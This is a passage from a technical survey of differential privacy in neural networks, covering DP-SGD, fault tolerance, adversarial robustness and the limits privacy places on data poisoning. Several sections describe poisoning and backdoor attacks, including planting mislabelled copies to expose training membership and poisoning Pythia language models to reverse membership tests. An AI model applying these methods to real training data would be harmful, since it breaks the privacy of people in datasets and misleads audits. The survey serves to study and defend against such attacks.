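However, that method adds fresh noise for one calculation at a time, whereas the noise from DP-SGD stays in the weights until later gradients correct it. A network with a single weight $w$ and loss $hw^2/2$ shows why this matters. Here $h$ is the curvature. Weight noise with variance $s^2$ raises the average loss by $hs^2/2$, so a valley that is ten times as sharp costs ten times as much. If the noise of variance $s^2$ is in the gradient instead, the weight ends up wandering around the minimum, which raises the average loss by

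$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta h)}$$

In a sharp valley each deviation costs more, but the gradient also pulls the weight back harder, and the two effects nearly cancel. If $\eta h$ rises from 0.1 to 1, the cost only about doubles. It becomes very large as $\eta h$ approaches 2, but ordinary gradient descent becomes unstable there too. Gradient noise therefore gives training a much weaker reason to prefer flat regions than weight noise does. (The example leaves out clipping.)

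DP-SGD's noise is also small compared with many hardware faults. With the settings of Tursynbek and colleagues, including a learning rate of 0.05, the noise moves each weight by about 0.00025 per step. Over their 50 passes through 60,000 images, these moves would add up to about 0.03 if no gradient corrected them, while a flipped sign bit can move a weight much further.

### What the generalization gap shows

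Duddu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on FashionMNIST with four levels of privacy, and compared it with plain training and with Tikhonov regularization.

| Training | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.06 | 89.92 | 7.14 |
| Tikhonov | 90.12 | 89.43 | 0.69 |
| Private, $\varepsilon_{dp}$ = 0.49 | 76.84 | 76.09 | 0.75 |
| Private, $\varepsilon_{dp}$ = 2.97 | 84.35 | 83.22 | 1.13 |
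| Private, $\varepsilon_{dp}$ = 24.66 | 87.72 | 86.26 | 1.46 |
| Private, $\varepsilon_{dp}$ = 2 million | 94.21 | 89.81 | 4.40 |

Stronger privacy goes with a smaller gap and lower accuracy. In a fully connected network, the gap was 1.01 points at the strongest privacy level, 8.29 at the weakest, and 9.98 with plain training. Duddu and colleagues conclude that privacy and fault tolerance are highly correlated.

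The most private network gets almost a quarter of its training images wrong, so it has little opportunity to overfit. Its small gap therefore doesn't show that it spreads its computation evenly over its weights.

The last row suggests that something other than the privacy guarantee itself narrows the gap. An $\varepsilon_{dp}$ of 2 million offers no meaningful protection, yet the gap is still 2.74 points smaller than with plain training. Clipping, the small amount of remaining noise or some other difference in the training settings could explain the smaller gap.

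Tikhonov regularization achieves a slightly smaller gap than the strongest privacy setting, and its test accuracy is 13 points higher. It gives no privacy guarantee, but an engineer who wanted only fault tolerance and trusted the gap as a measure of it would have no reason to choose DP-SGD.

The correlation is also partly built in, because the gap equals the advantage of the simplest membership attack. Differential privacy limits such attacks, so it tends to shrink the gap regardless of how neuron failures affect the network.

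### A theorem about records, not weights

Duddu and colleagues also prove that the generalization gap of a private network is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon_{dp}} - 1 + \delta_{dp}$$

and present this as a guarantee of fault tolerance. The bound on the gap follows from the definition of differential privacy. Take one training record, and let $p$ be the probability that a network trained with it misclassifies it. Differential privacy limits how much any probability can change when one record is removed, so a network trained without the record misclassifies it with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}p + \delta_{dp}$. For that network, the record is new data, just like a test example. Averaged over all records, the test error can therefore exceed the training error by at most $(e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}-1)p + \delta_{dp}$, where $p$ is now the average training error. Since $p$ can't be more than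 1, the theorem follows. It describes the average over many training runs, so a single network could have a larger gap.

The bound is very loose. At an $\varepsilon_{dp}$ of 0.49 it allows a gap of 63 points, while the observed gap was 0.75 points. Using the network's actual training error of about 23% instead of 1 lowers the bound to about 15 points, which is still 20 times the observed gap. For three of the four private networks in the table, $\varepsilon_{dp}$ exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so the theorem's bound is above 100 points and rules nothing out, because no gap can be that large.

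Even a tight bound would not establish fault tolerance, because a network can be stable when its training data changes but not when its weights do. Duddu and colleagues argue that privacy and fault tolerance are both forms of stability, since a private network should change little when one training record changes, and a fault-tolerant one should change little when part of the network does. But suppose an engineer adds a weight of 1 to a private network and multiplies all the output scores by it. The network gives the same answers, with the same gap and the same privacy guarantee. If that weight is then stuck at zero, every score becomes zero and the output is the same for every input.

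### Are private networks flatter?

In a university course project, *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, Hussain and Fang (2025) directly measured the flatness of private networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full set at every step, and tracked the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Ordinary gradient descent tends to increase this curvature until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where the steps start to overshoot.

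With private training, the curvature usually stayed below that level. But at the largest learning rate, it settled near the level when $\varepsilon_{dp}$ was 16 and above it when $\varepsilon_{dp}$ was 32 or 64. Networks trained with less noise were consistently sharper. With Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, the curvature in every private run stayed below the corresponding limit for ordinary training.

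Privacy may only have delayed the sharpening. Most private runs trained too slowly for the curvature to level off within 5,000 passes through the data. Slow training also prevented Hussain and Fang from testing values of $\varepsilon_{dp}$ below 16, so their results cover only weak privacy guarantees.

For language models, *Privacy-preserving Fine-tuning of Large Language Models through Flatness* (2024) reports that private training tends to end in sharp regions, where the loss rises quickly when the weights change. Its remedy includes adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang developed for adversarial training. *Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2023) instead uses sharpness-aware minimization, for many devices that train a shared model without pooling their data. The resulting networks were flatter and more robust to the privacy noise than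 networks trained with an ordinary private method.

The experiment closest to fault injection comes from *DPlis* (2021), which smooths the loss during private training by averaging it over random changes to the weights. After training, the researchers moved the weights along random directions and recorded the test accuracy and loss. Networks trained with smoothing tended to lie in flatter regions than those trained with DP-SGD alone. The experiment compared two kinds of private network, so it doesn't show whether either is more tolerant of faults than an ordinary one. But if smoothing can still make private networks noticeably flatter, then DP-SGD's own noise doesn't make them as flat as they could be, which is what the one-weight example would suggest.

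### Are private networks robust to adversarial examples?

Early tests suggested that private training makes networks easier to attack. Tursynbek and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits with and without DP-SGD. On unaltered images, the ordinary network was 99.14% accurate and the private one 96.53%. When an attacker could change each pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, their accuracies fell to 80.44% and 60.89%. The private network's decision boundary was also about 15% closer to the images on average.

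Non-adversarial changes to the images could be even more damaging. Brightening the images reduced the private network's accuracy to 27.62%, while the ordinary network was still 96.71% accurate. Over 31 such corruptions, including fog and blur, the private network's accuracy averaged 74.73% and the ordinary network's 90.72%. But the private network was almost as accurate as the ordinary one under some kinds of random pixel noise, so even its tolerance of faulty inputs depends heavily on the fault model.

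Tursynbek and colleagues found that privacy seemed to improve robustness when the clipping limit was large. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, showed that this was probably an illusion. In their networks with large clipping limits and a lot of noise, many gradients were zero and others were extremely large, so attacks that follow the gradient got stuck. An attack that uses only the network's predicted class avoided this problem. With the same permitted change to each image, it succeeded on 98.3% of images against one such private network and 19.1% against the ordinary network.

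Differential privacy did not always reduce robustness. With a small clipping limit of 1 and moderate noise, one of the two architectures that Boenisch and colleagues tested withstood slightly larger changes to its input under one attack than when trained without it (1.37 compared with 1.20). The other was less robust to the same attack at every privacy setting.

The strongest evidence that private networks can be robust comes from Bu and Zhang. They took a network pretrained on public images and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. Changing the clipping limit and learning rate does not affect the privacy guarantee, so they could search for the most robust settings without weakening it. The table compares those settings with ones chosen for ordinary accuracy.

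| Training | Settings chosen for | Accuracy, unaltered images (%) | Accuracy, attack of 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, $\varepsilon_{dp}$ = 2 | robustness | 89.69 | 68.85 |
| Private, $\varepsilon_{dp}$ = 2 | accuracy | 92.87 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary | robustness | 94.29 | 53.56 |
| Ordinary | accuracy | 94.55 | 15.99 |

Networks with the same privacy guarantee can be fairly robust or almost defenceless. Earlier researchers may have found private networks fragile partly because they chose settings to improve accuracy.

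Gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the private network's robustness. The network's accuracy fell to 1.20% under an attack of 16/255, and multi-step attacks worked slightly better than single-step ones, as they should when the gradients are informative. But Bu and Zhang did not use a gradient-free attack, so they can't rule out masking.

They trace the benefit to the clipping step in DP-SGD, using a linear classifier with two classes, one more spread out and so harder to classify. Without clipping, examples from the harder class produce larger gradients and have more influence on the boundary. With a very small clipping limit, every example has the same influence, and the boundary can settle where it is less accurate on unaltered inputs but more robust to attacks. The noise does not change the average update. If this also holds in larger networks, the robustness comes from clipping,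 which gives no privacy without the noise.

The result may not extend to networks that train all their layers privately. When Bu and Zhang did this with an 18-layer network on photographs of faces, an attack of 2/255 reduced its accuracy to about 1%, with or without privacy, though they had not tuned those settings carefully for robustness. In theory, the noise itself does some harm. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) finds that the privacy noise adds a term to the loss on adversarial examples. This term grows with the square root of the number of training steps, as the random movement of the weights would.

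A separate line of work uses the mathematics of differential privacy to make predictions robust to small input changes. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) treats the pixels of an image like the records in a dataset. The network adds noise when it makes a prediction, which guarantees that changing a few pixels can change the probabilities of its answers only slightly. This method does not protect the training data.

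By the same reasoning, a network that added fresh noise to its weights for every prediction could have a guarantee against small weight faults. DP-SGD provides no such guarantee because it adds noise only during training, and that noise hides changes to the training data, not to the finished weights.

### Private language models

Private training now works at a larger scale than in any of these image experiments. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model with 1 billion weights, trained entirely under differential privacy on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models. Many language models described as private use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which leaves the much larger pretraining dataset unprotected. VaultGemma is still less capable than comparable models trained without differential privacy.

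Its developers have released the model openly, so anyone could test its fault tolerance by flipping bits or setting weights to zero, or look for a "super weight" like the one in Llama-7B. Clipping limits how far any one example can move a weight, which might make a super weight less likely to form, but many examples could still move it in the same direction. Comparing the model with an existing Gemma model would not isolate the effect of privacy if the two also differed in size or training settings. A fair test would train the same architecture four times: with both clipping and noise, with only clipping, with only noise, and with neither.

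### Can a fault weaken the privacy guarantee?

After training, a random fault can't weaken the guarantee. Let $T$ be anything that happens to the finished network without using the training data, such as a particle flipping a bit. For any set $O$ of possible damaged networks,

$$P[T(M(D))\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}\,P[T(M(D'))\in O] + \delta_{dp}$$

This holds because the damaged network is in $O$ exactly when $T$ maps the original network into $O$. The networks that $T$ maps into $O$ also form a set, and differential privacy covers every set. If $T$ is random, the inequality holds for each possible fault and therefore for their average. This property is called *post-processing*. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Farokhi and Kaafar, 2020) uses a related principle to show that rounding the trained weights to a computer's finite precision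 can't increase the membership information they contain.

The post-processing guarantee also covers deliberate faults if the attacker chooses them using only the network and information unrelated to the training data. It doesn't cover an attacker who has seen the training records, because that attacker could decide to flip a particular bit only if Alice's record is among them, and anyone who inspected the bit would then learn about Alice.

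If a network has no privacy guarantee, a fault might expose information about the training data in its outputs, where an attacker who can't read the weights could use it. The damaged weights contain no more of this information than the intact ones did. A differentially private network's guarantee already covers attackers who can read every weight.

Repairing the damage can also weaken privacy. If an engineer retrains a faulty network on the same private records, the retraining must be differentially private too, and its privacy loss adds to that of the original training.

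During training, a fault's effect on the privacy guarantee depends on where it occurs. A flipped bit in the stored weights between two steps does not affect the guarantee, because each step of DP-SGD protects the records whatever weights it starts from. But if clipping fails, a gradient of length 50 could enter a sum in which each gradient should have length at most 1. With $\sigma = 1.3$, one record could then shift the sum by 38 standard deviations of the noise instead of at most 0.77, and its presence would be obvious.

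A fault in the noise generator could be just as harmful. If it outputs zero for a single weight at every step, that weight's updates reveal the clipped gradients, even if every other weight receives full noise. Testing the finished network's accuracy would not reveal the fault, because a network trained with less noise usually works at least as well. An engineer would have to check the clipping and the noise during training.

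## What does tolerance of corrupted training data have to do with privacy?

Tolerance of corrupted training data is provably linked to privacy, unlike tolerance of weight faults. Differential privacy limits how much a trained network can depend on any one record, whether that record is sensitive or wrong. A differentially private network therefore tolerates a few corrupted records. But the guarantee weakens quickly with each further record, and at common privacy settings it provides almost no protection. Conversely, statisticians can turn some methods that tolerate corrupted data into private ones, but only for problems much simpler than training a deep network.

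### Stability

A learning algorithm is *stable* if changing one training record hardly affects the result. The most common version, uniform stability, requires that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any test example $z$,

$$\big|E[\ell(M(D),z)] - E[\ell(M(D'),z)]\big| \le \gamma$$

Here $M(D)$ is the network trained on $D$, and the averages are over the randomness in training. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability as one of the few widely used ways to prove that a model will also do well on new data.

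Differential privacy is a stricter requirement of the same kind. It limits the change in the probability of every possible result, whereas uniform stability limits only the change in the average loss. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) calls it "simply a form of uniform stability for randomized algorithms". If the loss lies between 0 and $B$, a private algorithm is uniformly stable with

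$$\gamma = B\,(e^{\varepsilon_{dp}} - 1 + \delta_{dp})$$

according to a lemma in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026). The factor in brackets is the one that limited the generalization gap in the previous section, and it is just as loose here.

A stable algorithm isn't necessarily private. Suppose a company publishes the exact average salary of its 1,000 employees, all of whom earn between $0 and $100,000. Changing one salary moves the average by at most $100, so the average is stable. But anyone who knows the other 999 salaries can work out the last one. *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) treats it as well known that privacy implies stability, but considers the effect of stability on privacy less clear.

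### A limit on poisoning

Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, but it also has consequences for several. An attacker who changes $k$ records could do so one at a time, and each change can alter a probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}$. If $\tilde D$ is the altered dataset and $\delta_{dp}$ is zero, then for any set $O$ of possible networks,

$$P[M(D)\in O] \le e^{k\varepsilon_{dp}}\,P[M(\tilde D)\in O]$$

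This property is called *group privacy*. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used it to limit what an attacker can achieve by poisoning the training data. Their attacker knows the whole dataset and the training algorithm, but not the random numbers that the algorithm will draw. The attacker has a goal, such as making the network label certain pictures "dog", and a cost that measures how far the trained network is from that goal. If the cost is never negative and its average is $J(D)$ without poisoning, then

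$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon_{dp}}\,J(D)$$

In the proof, the average cost is the integral, over all thresholds $a$, of the probability that the cost exceeds $a$. Group privacy prevents any of these probabilities from falling by more than a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon_{dp}}$.

With an $\varepsilon_{dp}$ of 0.5, one poisoned record cannot lower the attacker's average cost below 61% of its clean value, and four records cannot lower it below 13.5%. The table gives the limit for other settings.

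| $\varepsilon_{dp}$ | 1 poisoned record | 4 records | 10 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 8 | 0.03% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A similar limit applies to an attacker who just wants the network to make mistakes. Poisoning $k$ records can multiply the average error by at most $e^{k\varepsilon_{dp}}$. If a network normally gets 5% of its test images wrong and $\varepsilon_{dp}$ is 0.5, four poisoned records can raise its expected error to at most 37%. With six records, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides a useful guarantee.

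The limit is weak because it shrinks exponentially with both $k$ and $\varepsilon_{dp}$. If 1% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images are wrong, $k$ is 500. To guarantee that 500 changed records can't halve the attacker's cost, $\varepsilon_{dp}$ would have to be below 0.0014. The private image classifiers in the previous section had values of 0.49 or higher.

DP-SGD has a nonzero $\delta_{dp}$, which weakens the guarantee further. For a cost between 0 and $\bar C$, Ma and colleagues' limit becomes

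$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon_{dp}}\Big(J(D)+\frac{\bar C\delta_{dp}}{e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}-1}\Big)-\frac{\bar C\delta_{dp}}{e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}-1}$$

and the cost can now reach zero. If the cost lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 without poisoning, an $\varepsilon_{dp}$ of 0.5 and a $\delta_{dp}$ of 0.00001 guarantee nothing once the attacker controls 21 records.

Private training may protect better than the theory guarantees. Ma and colleagues used gradient descent to search for harmful records and attacked two simple private methods, one that adds noise to the loss function and one that adds it to the finished model. The attacks worked when they could change enough records, but did less damage than the theoretical limit allows. As with the searches for harmful bit flips, a stronger attack might come closer to the limit.

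### Guarantees for single predictions

An engineer may care less about average cost than about whether poisoning can change the answer for a particular image. One way to guarantee the answer is to train many private networks on the same data, each with its own noise, and take a majority vote. Suppose the choice is between "cat" and "dog", and 99% of the networks answer "cat". With an $\varepsilon_{dp}$ of 0.5, changing seven records can raise the probability that a network answers "dog" from 1% to at most 33%, so "cat" still wins the vote. With eight, the limit is 55%, so a win for "cat" is no longer guaranteed.

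*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from the same idea. It uses the smallest possible $\delta_{dp}$ for every $\varepsilon_{dp}$, instead of a single pair of values, and treats added and removed records separately. It also adds noise to the test image, which extends the guarantees to *backdoor attacks*, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test image. In tests with DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it certified more predictions than an earlier analysis, which also did not account for the fact that changing more records can shift the sum of gradients further.

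The guarantees require training many networks to estimate how the vote would go, and the noise lowers accuracy. Other recent work includes *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which treats poisoning, privacy and the removal of training records in one framework, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026).

A network can also tolerate poisoning without being private. In deep partition aggregation, an engineer splits the training data into, for example, 100 parts, trains one network on each, and takes a majority vote. If 80 networks answer "cat" and 20 answer "dog", an attacker who adds or removes 29 records can change at most 29 votes, and "cat" still wins 51 to 49. But each network can still memorize its own part of the data. If the engineer published one of the 100 networks, chosen at random, each person in the data would have a 1% chance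 of being in that network's part, and there would be no limit on what the network might reveal about them if they were.

### From robust statistics to private statistics

The idea that tolerance of corrupted data could help with privacy comes from statistics. Dwork and Lei pointed out in 2009 that estimators designed to withstand such data are a good starting point for designing private estimators.

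If the nine employees of a small company earn 26, 27, 28, 29, 30, 31, 32, 33 and 900 thousand dollars, their mean salary is 126 thousand, and replacing one salary could move the mean to almost any value. The median is 30 thousand, and replacing one salary can move it only as far as 29 or 31 thousand.

The median is robust but not private, since it reveals one employee's exact salary. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness doesn't automatically make a method private. Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while robustness guarantees assume that most of the data come from a well-behaved source. A private method also has to hide ordinary records, such as the salary of 30, and not just outliers, such as the salary of 900.

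Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, independently found the same general way to bridge this gap. They give every possible answer $t$ a score, which is the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the robust method return $t$. They then choose an answer at random, with

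$$P(t) \propto e^{-\varepsilon_{dp}\,\text{score}(t)/2}$$

The table shows the scores for the median of the nine salaries, and each answer's weight in the random choice when $\varepsilon_{dp}$ is 0.5.

| Answer (thousand dollars) | Records to change | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 29 or 31 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 28 or 32 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 27 or 33 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 26, or anything from 34 to 900 | 4 | 0.37 |
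| below 26 or above 900 | 5 | 0.29 |

The result is private because changing one record changes each score by at most 1. Each weight, and therefore the sum of the weights, then changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_{dp}/2}$. Each probability is a weight divided by this sum, so it changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}$.

With only nine employees, the result is also useless. If the answer can be any whole number of thousands from 1 to 1,000, there are so many bad answers that the method has only about a 1.3% chance of returning an answer between 27 and 33. The private answer becomes more accurate as the median becomes harder to corrupt. If the company instead has 909 employees, with 101 at each of the nine salaries, moving the median to 29 or 31 takes 51 changed records, and the method returns 30 with a probability of more than 99.999%.

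Asi and colleagues state how robust the original method must be. It has to stay accurate when an attacker corrupts a share $\tau$ of the $n$ records, where

$$\tau \ge \frac{2\big(d\,\log(R/\alpha_0+1)+\log(1/\beta)\big)}{n\,\varepsilon_{dp}}$$

Here $d$ is how many numbers the method estimates, $R$ is the largest possible size of the answer, $\alpha_0$ is the desired precision, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. When $d$ is small, the conversion is also provably close to the best possible. The lowest error that any private method can guarantee is then about the same as the lowest error possible when an attacker corrupts roughly $1/\varepsilon_{dp}$ records.

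The reverse conversion needs no construction, because group privacy already makes a private estimate robust. If the estimate has a 0.1% chance of being badly wrong on clean data and $\varepsilon_{dp}$ is 0.5, that chance is at most 15% after ten records are corrupted. A private method that fails less often on clean data can therefore tolerate more corruption, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that some can tolerate corruption of a fixed share of the data.

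*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) finds that the conversion also works when the goal is to describe the data themselves, such as the average of a sample, rather than the population they came from. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) considers a data owner who wants a private answer from a function supplied by someone else. The paper notes that a function is robust in the statisticians' sense exactly when adding or removing a few records changes its value only slightly.

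### Why the conversion fails for deep networks

The condition on $\tau$ becomes impossible to meet when a method estimates millions of numbers. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If $\varepsilon_{dp}$ is 0.5 and the logarithm is about 1, $\tau$ would have to be at least 880, but it can't exceed 1, which means that all of the data is corrupted. Lowering the required $\tau$ to 1% would take about 4.4 billion images.

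The theorem also measures error as the distance between the estimate and the true value. That makes sense for a median, but a network's weights have no single true value. For example, the original and rescaled networks in the second section have very different weights but give identical outputs.

Calculating the scores would also be infeasible, because it would require finding, for every possible network, the smallest change to the dataset that makes training produce that network. The general method is too slow to use even for simpler problems, but Hopkins and colleagues made it practical in special cases, such as estimating the mean and covariance of data that follow a bell curve in many dimensions.

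For deep networks, there is a general proof that privacy implies tolerance of corrupted data, but no general proof of the converse. An engineer who finds that a network is still accurate after training on some wrong labels therefore can't be sure whether it is private.

### Why weight faults are different

Group privacy compares networks trained on different datasets, so it gives no guarantee about damage to a trained network's weights. Splitting neurons, as in the second section, makes a network more tolerant of weight faults without changing its outputs, so this tolerance does not limit what the network reveals about its training data.

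### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker can also use corrupted data to find out who is in the rest of the training set. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed this with an attacker who adds a few records before training and can only query the network afterwards.

A simple example is a classifier that gives each picture the most common label among the three most similar training pictures. An attacker can find out whether a certain cat picture is in the training data by adding one copy labelled "cat", one copy labelled "dog", and a nearly identical picture labelled "dog", then asking the classifier to label the original. If the original is in the data, the three most similar pictures are the original and its two exact copies, so the classifier answers "cat". If it is not, they are the three pictures the attacker added, and the classifier answers "dog".

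For deep networks, Tramèr and colleagues added copies of the target image, all with the same wrong label. The network learns the wrong label, so the correctly labelled original becomes an outlier with an unusually strong influence. Correctly labelled copies would not help, because the network would be confident about the image whether or not the training data included the original.

For example, networks trained without poisoning gave the right label for one CIFAR-10 picture of a ship a confidence of 99.98% or more, whether or not they had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, confidence in the right label ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% in networks that had trained on the original, and from 0% to 2.4% in the others. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that a network had trained on the original.

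The table gives the share of members that the attacker identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack is LiRA unless otherwise noted.

| Test | Without poisoning (%) | With poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 mislabelled copies per target | 7 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100, mislabelled copies | 22 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10, the 5% of images hardest to identify, 4 copies | 0.1 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, one confidence threshold and no shadow models, 16 copies | 0.1 | 43 |
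| CIFAR-10, attacker supplies half of all the data | 9 | 16 |

Poisoning did the most harm to the images that had been safest. It made little difference to the 5% that were easiest to identify, 73% of which the attacker could already identify. In the last test, the attacker gave all of their own 12,500 images the same label, without targeting particular images. This made the other party's images from the remaining classes stand out. Such an attack could happen if two hospitals pooled their records to train a model and one was dishonest.

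Someone checking only the network's accuracy might not notice the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 images at once, adding up to 4,000 mislabelled copies to about 25,000 genuine images, test accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%.

They point out that differential privacy would prevent the attack, because its guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one. If $\delta_{dp}$ is negligible, the true-positive rate of any membership attack is at most $e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}$ times its false-positive rate. With an $\varepsilon_{dp}$ of 0.5, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.16% of members, however many records they poison. The guarantee rules out the 59% true-positive rate in the table only if $\varepsilon_{dp}$ is below about 6.4.

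Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler defence, which caps each example's loss, instead of training private networks to check this. A cap of 1 made the targeted attack much weaker but barely weakened the ordinary membership attack. A cap of 0.001 brought the ordinary attack close to chance but lowered the network's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success.

### Label noise

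Most wrong labels are accidents, which are usually easier to tolerate than deliberate errors because they are spread across different classes. Suppose a training set contains 100 very similar cat pictures and 60 of them have wrong labels. If the errors are random and there are nine other classes, each wrong class gets about seven labels and "cat" still has 40. If an attacker labels all 60 "dog", then "dog" outnumbers "cat" 60 to 40.

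The same difference affects privacy. When Tramèr and colleagues gave four copies of a target image four different wrong labels, the membership attack did worse at low false-positive rates than it had without poisoning. The network spread its confidence over many classes, and adding the original image to the training data hardly changed that.

But accidental label noise can still harm privacy. It usually mislabels many different images once each, and a network can learn each wrong label only by memorizing it. Without poisoning, Tramèr and colleagues could identify some images as training data, including a bird that CIFAR-10 labels "cat" and a horse that looks like a deer. A network that hasn't trained on the bird is unlikely to call it a cat, so high confidence in "cat" is strong evidence that the picture was in the training data.

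How a network copes with label noise therefore matters for privacy. If it ignores the wrong label on the bird, the label does no damage and the picture doesn't stand out. If it memorizes the label, the picture is exposed, but the network may still classify other birds correctly, so an accuracy test would show good tolerance. Differential privacy favours ignoring the label because it limits how much the network can learn from any one picture.

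### Poisoning that misleads membership tests

Membership tests can also serve as evidence, for example when an author claims that a company trained a language model on their book. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed that corrupted training data can make such tests give the wrong answer.

They used a broad definition of membership, because a model can learn the content of a text from a close copy. Under one version, a target text counts as a member if any text in the training data shares a run of seven tokens (words or parts of words) with it. To make a member look like a non-member, the attacker takes a training text that shares such a run with the target and replaces it with a text that also shares one but otherwise has little in common with the target. To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker adds training texts that share no such run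 with the target but produce similar activations in the model.

Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 test texts, with one poisoned text for each member and ten for each non-member. The best membership test on the 6.9-billion-weight model compared its loss with a reference model's. Poisoning reduced this test's AUC from 0.647 to 0.089, so it ranked a random non-member above a random member about 91% of the time. The AUC of a simple test based on the loss fell from 0.587 to 0.252. The attack also worked on models with 2.7 billion and 12 billion weights.

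Combining evidence from many texts, which can help a publisher with a large collection, did not solve the problem. Before poisoning, a test on whole collections gave a p-value of 0.007 for the collection the model had trained on, which is strong evidence of training, and 0.952 for the one it had not. After poisoning, the values were 0.999 and less than 0.001, so the test identified the wrong collection as training data.

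The best test was the easiest to reverse, and a theorem in the paper suggests why. Let a test's advantage be its average score for members minus its average score for non-members. The theorem states that

$$A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{poisoned}} \le \delta^*$$

where $\delta^*$ measures how imperfectly the poisoned texts imitate the effect of real ones. Suppose members score 0.7 on average and non-members 0.4, an advantage of 0.3. If the imitation is perfect, $\delta^*$ is zero and the advantage after poisoning is −0.3 or lower. The theorem allows the attacker to replace every text that makes the target a member, which may be unrealistic for a widely copied book. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, where each text has more influence than it would among the billions in pretraining.

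Strong differential privacy would prevent a few texts, planted or genuine, from changing the model much. That would make this manipulation harder, but the membership test would hardly work even on clean data.
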